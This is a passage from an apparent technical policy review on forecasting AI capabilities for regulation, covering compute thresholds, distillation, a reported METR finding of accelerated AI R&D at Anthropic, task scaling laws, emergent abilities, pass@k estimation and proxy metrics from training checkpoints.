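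Distillation lets a small model benefit from compute that is not counted in its own training total. The developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to write answers or worked solutions, and trains a weaker model, the student, to imitate them. Suppose the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the student has 10 billion parameters and learns from 2 trillion tokens of the teacher's text. Training the student takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the teacher has 500 billion parameters and uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, writing the text takes about another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together, the two steps take well below 10²⁵ FLOP.

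A distilled model is usually weaker than the model it learned from, so distillation is less of a problem for forecasting the most capable model in the world than for setting a compute threshold meant to catch every dangerous model. Once one company has built a model with a dangerous skill, others with access to its output may be able to reproduce part of that skill with much less compute.

Developers have also moved spending from pre-training to RL, and to the computation a model performs while it works on a task. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued in a December 2024 comment that scaling was continuing, but that people now had to count the compute used after training too (quoted in Willison, 2024). California's threshold includes RL in training compute, but no training threshold covers computation while a model is in use. A company can give its own staff far more of this computation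 than customers normally buy, so two groups with the same weights may have access to very different capabilities.

Both changes coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that these models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as others on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth.

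Some of this speed may have been temporary. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 once RL took up a sizable share of compute. This is plausible because a company that already spends half its training compute on RL can't scale up RL much faster than its overall supply of chips. If RL uses 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%, but if RL uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

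### Faster progress without faster compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's total research compute and the time horizon of its models, a measure of capability, grew exponentially at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. The paper's theoretical model assumes the link is causal, so slower growth in compute would mean slower growth in time horizons. But two quantities that both rise steadily for seven years will look related whether or not one causes the other to rise. Periods when only one of them changes pace are more informative about causation.

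Anthropic has recently had such a period. METR staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on compute, benchmarks and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that the company's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Compute presumably still contributed, but it was growing no faster than before.

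In an invented example, a company's index score rises by 10 points a year while its compute grows fivefold each year. A forecaster who credits the whole gain to compute would expect another 10 points from the next fivefold increase. If progress then sped up by a factor of 1.9, the score would rise by 19 points instead.

The size of the speedup is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and many of Anthropic's benchmark scores are close to the maximum. Overall, METR judges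 that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders with only public data would have seen less of the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a speedup of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three such models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

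METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting human researchers. If so, the efficiency factor in a forecast depends partly on how good the developer's latest models are at research, and an assumed constant rate of algorithmic progress will be too low whenever those models improve sharply. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

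Experienced forecasters had expected less. TheZvi notes that METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The result may also bear on Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Tracking the growth of training compute would not have revealed this.

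Anthropic has better information than compute alone. METR says the internal data the company shared with it included forecasts of a future model's metrics. The public can't see what those forecasts predicted, how wide their error bars were or how earlier ones turned out. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that METR could not describe some of the material, including the details of the forecasts and the estimates of algorithmic progress. Outsiders therefore can't use Anthropic's record to judge how reliable such forecasts are.

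### Choosing which runs to examine

Compute is still a reasonably good way to decide which runs to examine first. The largest runs are expensive, need many chips and are hard to hide, and the attainable scores in Zhang and Jin's data rise with compute on every benchmark. A regulator can ask for a forecast and a security plan before a planned run of 10²⁷ FLOP starts, and can usually leave a run of 10²² FLOP alone unless the model is specialized or learns from a much stronger one.

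The compute threshold has to fall over time if it is meant to catch the same level of ability. Suppose a regulator wants to examine any model that could match what 10²⁶ FLOP achieved two years earlier. At Ho and Besiroglu's central estimate, the threshold should fall by a factor of eight, to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator who wanted a safety margin would use the fast end of their interval, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lowering the threshold would require more companies to file paperwork for harmless models, so the first review should be cheap.

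Regulators could also use curves like those in *Prescriptive Scaling* to set a rough limit on training compute. Suppose the best models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP score 50% on a dangerous skill, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points. A limit of about 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would keep scores below 60%. If better post-training then added 5 points at every level of compute, the limit would have to fall to 2.6 × 10²⁵, and if it added 12 points, to 6.8 × 10²⁴. Regulators would therefore need to refit the curve often. *Prescriptive Scaling* reports that a well-chosen sample using about 20% of the full testing budget gives nearly the same curves, which makes frequent updates practical.

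A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A rule could avoid this by covering all of a company's models once the company is large enough. Amodei's proposed test, which uses company size as well as compute, partly does this, but it would still exempt a small company that had distilled a dangerous skill from someone else's model.

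## How far pre-training loss predicts scores on tasks

A forecast of loss can account for better data and algorithms, which a forecast from compute alone misses. But capability thresholds concern what a model can do, so a developer still has to convert the forecast loss into a score on some task. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this with public models. The best forecasts come within a few percentage points on simple benchmarks, provided the planned model follows the same recipe as the trial models, the trial models already do better than chance, and the planned run isn't too much larger than the trials.

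### From compute to loss to score

Forecasters usually fit two curves, one that predicts loss from the size of the run and another that predicts the task score from the loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested this method on individual benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters), training each size on four amounts of data, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used these models to predict the scores of two larger OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models combined.

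Average loss on general text can be a poor guide to a particular exam, so they used a task loss, which measures how improbable a model finds the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. They fitted it with

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This is the scaling law for loss with separate terms for model size and data. The conversion to a score uses an S-curve,

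accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b,

because a weak model guesses at random and a strong one approaches 100%.

For MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on academic subjects, the fitted curves are L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45 and accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62))). For the 7-billion-parameter model, the terms of the loss are about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.45, which add up to 0.75 and give an accuracy of about 52%. The model scored about 49%, and the original forecast missed by only 0.6 points. The calculation here differs from that forecast because it uses constants rounded to two decimal places, and a tiny error in an exponent can move the result by two or three points.

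The accuracy of the forecasts varied a lot between benchmarks. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Error, 7 billion parameters | Error, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic exams | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1.2 | 1.7 |
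| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points. The large misses on the two ARC benchmarks were underestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error for someone trying to rule out an ability. Errors in converting loss to accuracy tended to be larger on benchmarks where the largest ladder model's loss varied more across its last ten checkpoints, which gives a forecaster some warning of which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues had already excluded two benchmarks as too noisy, so a forecaster who can't choose the task should expect somewhat worse results.

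The predictions were also less accurate when they extrapolated further. Using the same ladder to predict a model with 32 billion parameters produced larger errors overall, although they stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Shrinking the ladder to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute raised the error on MMLU from 1.3% of the true score to about 12%.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

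A ladder is useful only if the small models show some trace of the ability. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody can predict them simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. If breaking into networks is an emergent ability, a developer's trial models would all score zero, and the forecast for the full-size model would also be zero.

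Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth and predictable improvement.

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, the grader accepts it only if every token is correct, and the model's errors are independent. If the model gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

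| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (−ln p) | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% |

The accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. On 100 questions, the model with an accuracy of 0.70 per token has a 92% chance of getting none right, and the one at 0.80 has a 31% chance.

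Plotting the logarithm of the score removes the distortion. If Q is the share of whole answers that are correct, then −ln Q = 20 · (−ln p), so the logarithm of the score is proportional to the loss per token and shows a smooth trend where the raw score shows a jump. This works only if the small models succeed often enough for Q to be measurable.

The jump is still real for anyone who uses the model. An exploit with one wrong memory address usually fails, even if the other 19 tokens are correct. If Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right, developers can anticipate such a jump by tracking a metric that improves more smoothly than the success rate, but they still have to prepare for it.

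Their explanation doesn't cover every case. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that they allowed for some genuine discontinuities, and Du, Zeng and colleagues seem to have found some in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight of them improved from the start. On the other four, an exam and a set of mathematics word problems in each language, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb. The threshold remained when the researchers rescored the two exams with continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

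They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each. These stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks, so a forecaster with only the small models would have had no trend to extend. The loss of 2.2 applies to their training text and isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures, but Pachocki describes a similar pattern.

Bhagia and colleagues found a sudden jump in scores that looks more like a product of the test format. Their main results come from a format in which the tester measures the model's loss on each possible answer and takes the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the more familiar multiple-choice format, the model sees all the options and replies with a letter. Small models often do no better than chance in the multiple-choice format, even on questions where the loss-based format shows steady progress. The 7-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice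 scores suddenly improved after about 70,000 training steps and the 13-billion-parameter model's after about 20,000, in each case on all the benchmarks at once. The models probably learned how to answer with a letter at those points, since a model is unlikely to learn science, social situations and physical common sense at the same moment.

Randomness in training can also produce a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this debate, includes cases in which some runs acquire an ability and others don't, even though they differ only in their random starting point. The average over many runs can then rise gradually even though each run either succeeds or fails. A developer usually trains a frontier model once, so even an accurate forecast of the average could be of little use.

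*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside the models. It leaves open which jumps reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a given task has a smooth measure, and has to look for one and check that it changes across the small models.

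### How wrong answers weaken the forecast

Multiple-choice tests have their own forecasting problem, although they should be easier to forecast than 20-token answers because the model doesn't have to get a long sequence exactly right. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified the problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They measured how closely a model's result on each question followed its training compute, using five model families and 12 benchmarks.

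They began with the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which follows compute closely. A tester turns this into a score in several steps:

1. Convert the logarithm into an ordinary probability.
2. Divide by the total probability of all the options offered, which gives the correct answer's share.
3. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

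On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting it to an ordinary probability made no difference, because the correlations used only the models' rankings, which the conversion doesn't change. Dividing that probability by the total probability of all the answer options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

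Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the correct one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01. The correct answer has 67% of the combined probability, so the model gets the question right. A larger model might give the correct answer 0.04 and the wrong one 0.05. The correct answer's probability has doubled, but its share has fallen to 44%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting both probabilities, and loss on the correct answer measures only one of them.

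This also limits the remedy suggested in 2023, which was to switch to a continuous measure such as the Brier score. That score is based on the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team found that switching to it did not restore the link between scores and compute. They think scaling laws for the wrong answers may be possible, since those probabilities also change with compute.

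The ladder study tested a similar approach, using a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. Once its value was known, this loss predicted accuracy better overall, but forecasts that relied on it were worse on several benchmarks. On MMLU, the errors rose to 9.0 and 10.4 points. The new loss varied so little between models that small errors in predicting it led to large errors in the predicted score. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to random guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%.

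Hacking tests don't usually list wrong options, so they don't have this problem. They are more like the test with the 20-token answer, but their answers are much longer and there are many ways to succeed.

### How many tasks follow a trend

Forecasts that succeed on a few tasks may fail on many others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that performance on 18 of them (39%) rose smoothly along a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

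That figure is not a general success rate for forecasting. Lourie and colleagues count sudden, S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is difficult to extrapolate, but the ladder method routinely fits S-curves. A task can also look trendless because the models being compared are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a collection of models with a narrow range of losses and a clearer trend in one with a wider range. Still, a developer who assumes a new task will follow a simple trend has a good chance of being wrong.

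Even on a single task, the trend can depend on details that seem harmless. Scores on CommonsenseQA improved steadily in one research group's models but went up and down in another's. The groups used different architectures and question formats, and one offered fewer answer choices. The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie's team compared models trained on two different bodies of web text, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. One set of models looked better when the team measured loss on ordinary web pages, but the other looked better when the team measured it on computer code.

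The CoQA result is a problem for applying the same loss limit to every company. Two companies' models, trained on different data, could have the same loss on OpenAI's code but quite different abilities elsewhere, even before post-training.

Pre-training loss predicts task scores much more reliably when the training data stay the same. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with equal loss had nearly equal scores if they used the same data, tokenizer and architecture. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities even if researchers randomize the architecture, as long as the composition of the training data doesn't change. The relationship between loss and score differs greatly between tasks, and scores don't always rise as loss falls.

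### Forecasting the score directly

A forecaster can also leave loss out and predict the score from the training budget. Krajewski and colleagues did this at Apple with 130 training runs, using models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. Their formula is

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy and C is training compute. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale the accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. The 20-token example suggests why this might work, since −ln Q there is proportional to the loss per token. To take an invented case, suppose α is 0.15 and a model scores 30% on a coding test. Ten times the compute would raise the score to about 43%, and another tenfold increase to about 55%.

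Krajewski and his co-authors fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks and was largest, at 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct formula and 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the two-stage method's larger errors to the way an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

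Bhagia's team had found the opposite. Their own single-step formula missed by more than 30 points on average, and they recommended keeping the two stages. The results are compatible, because that formula had seven adjustable constants fitted to only 16 finished models, while Krajewski's has two for each benchmark, fitted to many more runs. The two studies also extrapolated over very different distances. The largest run in Bhagia's ladder used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute. Nobody has shown that the direct formula would beat the two-stage method over that distance.

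Most of these benchmarks let a model choose among options, but writing an exploit requires producing the answer. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues studied tasks of this kind in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). They ran a backtest, using only earlier data to predict a result they already had, on Pythia, an open family of eight models. They used the models and checkpoints trained with less compute to predict how often the model trained with the most would solve 128 math problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

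On GSM8K, forecasts from compute became reliable once the data included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, or about a thirtieth if the models had 10,000 attempts at each problem. With one or 100 attempts, the error then settled at around 10% of −ln Q, where Q is the share of problems solved. For a model that really solves 60% of the problems, that means a forecast between 57% and 63%. For a model that solves 2%, it means a forecast between 1.4% and 3.0%, which is within about one percentage point but could be off by half the true score.

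The fitted curve for a single attempt also shows how much such forecasts depend on the training recipe. It described Pythia well, but it includes a floor of about 2 for −ln Q, so it levels off at a score of about 14% however much compute the developer adds. Models trained in other ways now solve nearly all problems of this kind, so the curve would have been badly misleading about language models in general.

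Schaeffer and Levi's team also tried predicting success from the probability a model gives to a worked solution written in advance. On GSM8K, the fitted constants in the formula relating the two hardly changed, even when the team fitted them using only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. The forecasts were no more accurate than those based on compute, but this stability may make the method useful for tasks on which small models never succeed.

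### Forecasting from the start of a run

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to make the forecasts instead of choosing a formula. The network was trained on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. To forecast a new run, it takes the task scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 separate pieces of text, then predicts the scores for the rest of training. It can't make a forecast before training starts, but a developer could use it while there is still time to stop the run.

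Over 66 tasks, the network's predictions missed by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-curve from loss to score. The S-curve had an advantage, because Hu and his co-authors gave it the true future loss instead of a forecast. The network also did better on models unlike those it had learned from, including ones with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. A developer setting a safety margin needs a tested estimate of the error. The network gave a range with each forecast that was meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and it did so 77.6% of the time.

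An error of 2 points is less impressive on tasks where scores barely change. On MMLU, always guessing the average score of past models gives an error of 3.9 points, and the network only halves that. On HellaSwag, the network cuts the error from 6.6 points to 0.5. It correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the better score on a task 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the S-curve.

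Adding the average loss to the early task scores gave no further benefit. About 90% of the improvement over the S-curve came from using a flexible network and the early scores, and the other 10% came from the separate token probabilities. Loss can still be useful before a run, when there are no early scores, but once a run has begun, developers have better evidence than the average loss.

### What the successful forecasts have in common

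The successful tests all had favorable conditions. The table gives the largest target in each main test and how much more compute it had than the largest run or checkpoint used for the forecast.

| Study | Largest target | Increase in compute | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | About 200 times | 4 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 17 billion parameters | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points |
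| Schaeffer and Levi | 12 billion parameters | Up to about 100 times | 10% of −ln Q |
| Hu and colleagues | 12 billion parameters | 5 times | 2 points |

Three of the four studies used the same training recipe for the small models and the target. When Krajewski and colleagues changed the recipe by removing code and mathematics from the training data, leaving only web text, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics fell to about chance. Hu's network handled new recipes better, but only because it used data from the first fifth of the new model's training.

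The small models also had to be good enough for their scores to be informative. Krajewski's team used only results at least 5 points above chance and found that fits could be brittle below a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests other predictors over an 18-fold increase in compute. It describes the direct formula as having the same restrictions, since it applies to a single training recipe and to scores above chance.

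The limit on distance is easier for a rich company to meet. If the two orders of magnitude found for Pythia hold at the frontier, a developer planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need a comparable model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Training it would take 1% of the main run's compute, although the trial model would itself reach the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The developer would have to use the new recipe for the trial, since an older model trained on older data might follow a different curve.

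It is uncertain whether the rule holds for frontier models. Even the 32-billion-parameter model in the ladder study used only 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the outside estimate for GPT-4. Krajewski's largest runs used roughly a five-hundredth of that estimate. Companies have forecast scores on a few benchmarks for much larger models, including Meta for Llama 3 and OpenAI for GPT-4, but most public tests that cover many tasks and have known forecast errors are at this smaller scale. These smaller tests also stop at pre-training, so their errors don't account for whatever post-training adds.

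The tasks are also much simpler than an attack on a network. A forecast that is off by 2 points on a school science test would rarely change a safety decision, but the same error on each step of a long attack could. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and the forecaster expects a model to succeed at each one 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model can't retry, it would complete the attack 21% of the time. If the true rate per step is 93%, it would complete the attack only 11% of the time, and if the true rate is 97%, 40% of the time. Real attackers can often retry a failed step or find another route, which makes success more likely and harder to forecast.

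## What smaller models and unfinished training runs reveal

Small models often fail every time on the hardest tasks, so forecasters have no trend to extend. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of the problems, and the version with 70 billion solved 0.16%.

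Several groups have learned more from small models that fail a task by training them for it, letting them try thousands of times, or measuring something other than success. A developer that has already started training a new model can also test unfinished copies of it.

### Fine-tuning small models for the task

Snell's team found that a model fine-tuned on examples of a task begins to succeed at a higher pre-training loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning therefore reveals the ability in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data raises the loss threshold further. If a forecaster can measure how this threshold changes with the amount of data, they should be able to extrapolate to the loss at which an ordinary prompt will be enough.

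The team describes a model's score with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

A program fits all the constants together, and the forecaster then sets D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

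As an example with invented numbers, suppose that α is 1, k is 0.05 and C is 1.70, using natural logarithms. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples then begin to succeed at a loss of 2.13, and models fine-tuned on 500 begin at 2.01. A forecaster whose best small model has a loss of 1.95 can observe both of these thresholds. The curve predicts that a model with five examples in its prompt will begin to succeed at a loss of about 1.78, which is lower than any of the small models has reached.

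Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They used checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model to predict when the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models would begin to succeed on four benchmarks. All four predictions met the team's standard for success, which was to come within 0.1 of the true loss. The team then removed the later checkpoints to see how early it could have made the forecast.

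| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead the method worked (training compute) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic exams | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure slightly overstates how far ahead the method can forecast, because a forecast made between two successful ones just missed the standard. Even a factor of four gives little warning to a developer whose next model will use ten times the compute of its last. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but those smaller models already had some success at the task.

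OpenLLaMA models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss, even after fine-tuning, so a forecaster can apply the method to checkpoints from a single run instead of training many small models. If the fourfold lead also held within a frontier run, the developer could learn a quarter of the way through whether an ability would appear by the end.

The team also applied the method to Llama 2 and APPS, and predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta did not release a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody can check the prediction.

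Forecasting hacking this way would be harder. A long attack combines many skills, and Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less with such tasks. The flat-then-rising line is designed to find where an ability begins and is a poor guide to how good the model will eventually become. The forecast also concerns a model that someone only prompts, whereas a thief with a copy of the weights can fine-tune them. In the invented example, a developer worried about theft should therefore prepare for the ability to appear at a loss of 2.13, long before the model reaches 1.78.

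### Measuring tiny success rates

A score of zero may only mean that the test included too few attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 attempts.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Below 0.01% | Practically none |
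| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Below 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

After 100 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Very low success rates are worth measuring because they can reveal a trend that ordinary scores don't show. Suppose a small model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and a second model, with ten times the compute, succeeds once in 1,000. If success follows the power law that Krajewski's team fitted to simpler benchmarks, a model with a hundred times the compute of the second will succeed about 2% of the time. But if the second model's true rate is 2 in 1,000, the forecast rises to about 6%. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, even 10,000 attempts would produce only about ten successes, so the standard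 error would be almost a third of the estimated rate.

An average over many problems needs more care, because models with the same average can differ greatly. A model that solves 1% of a set of problems on its first attempt might have a 1% chance on every problem, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve about 63% of them. Or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts would not raise its score.

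In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimate how the chance of success varies from problem to problem. The most common older method plots the logarithm of the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts and extends a straight line. The researchers found that its predictions are often badly wrong when there are few samples, and sometimes exceed 100% of the problems. One reason is that the straight line may hold only for large numbers of attempts. Another is that a standard regression treats the points as independent, although they all come from the same samples.

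Their replacement assumes that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A program finds the parameters that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The expected share of problems solved within k attempts is then

1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. They also give each new attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far, because the result of many attempts depends almost entirely on the hardest problems.

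The test used records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in three collections, covering programming contests, competition mathematics and harmful requests that a model should refuse. The new method, using small samples of these records, came closest to the true results across the models and collections. It isn't clear how much the choice of problems contributed, because its separate benefit appeared mainly in simulated data.

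The method assumes that every attempt starts fresh, with the same chance of success, which excludes a model that reads an error message and repairs its code. Hacking agents do this routinely, so the formula could underestimate them. The records also can't test predictions about success rates below about 1 in 10,000. An hours-long attack on a cyber range is usually impractical to repeat thousands of times, unlike a short programming problem.

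Kazdan and colleagues predict how the same model will perform with more attempts. A developer still has to extrapolate from the small model to the planned one, but can start from a better measurement of the small model.

### Reading an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to predict parts of a correct solution when given one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses this to replace accuracy with measures that change earlier in training. The tester feeds the model a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model and records the probabilities it assigns at each token. The tester can then calculate how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses, how uncertain the model was, or how confidently it preferred a wrong token. Some of the measures give extra weight to rare tokens or to places where the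 model was uncertain. The paper combines ten such statistics with eight weightings to get 80 candidate measures, all of which need only one pass through each solution.

One test used public checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into the run. Forecasts from the new measures had a typical error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The new measures were not more accurate on every benchmark. On HellaSwag they missed by 0.3 points and loss missed by 9.4, but on ARC-Easy they missed by 4.9 and loss was almost exact.

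For harder reasoning problems, the team forecast only the measures themselves, which followed smooth curves over a fourfold increase in compute. The team didn't show that early checkpoints can predict final accuracy on those problems. They also didn't test whether the curves from one model size apply to another, or whether the method works for agents.

A developer could try this with a written record of a successful attack, scoring how well each checkpoint predicts the expert's next command. The score could miss progress, because there may be many ways into a network and a model could be learning one that the expert didn't use. The best measure also differed from task to task, so a forecaster would have to choose one for hacking before knowing which works.

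### Why a checkpoint looks weaker than the finished model

Checkpoints of the successor reduce the guesswork because they share the finished model's architecture and data. But test results from a checkpoint in the middle of a run understate what the model can already do.

The main reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Developers keep it high for much of the run so that the model learns quickly, but the large updates also keep the weights from settling. When developers lower the rate near the end, the model's scores rise.

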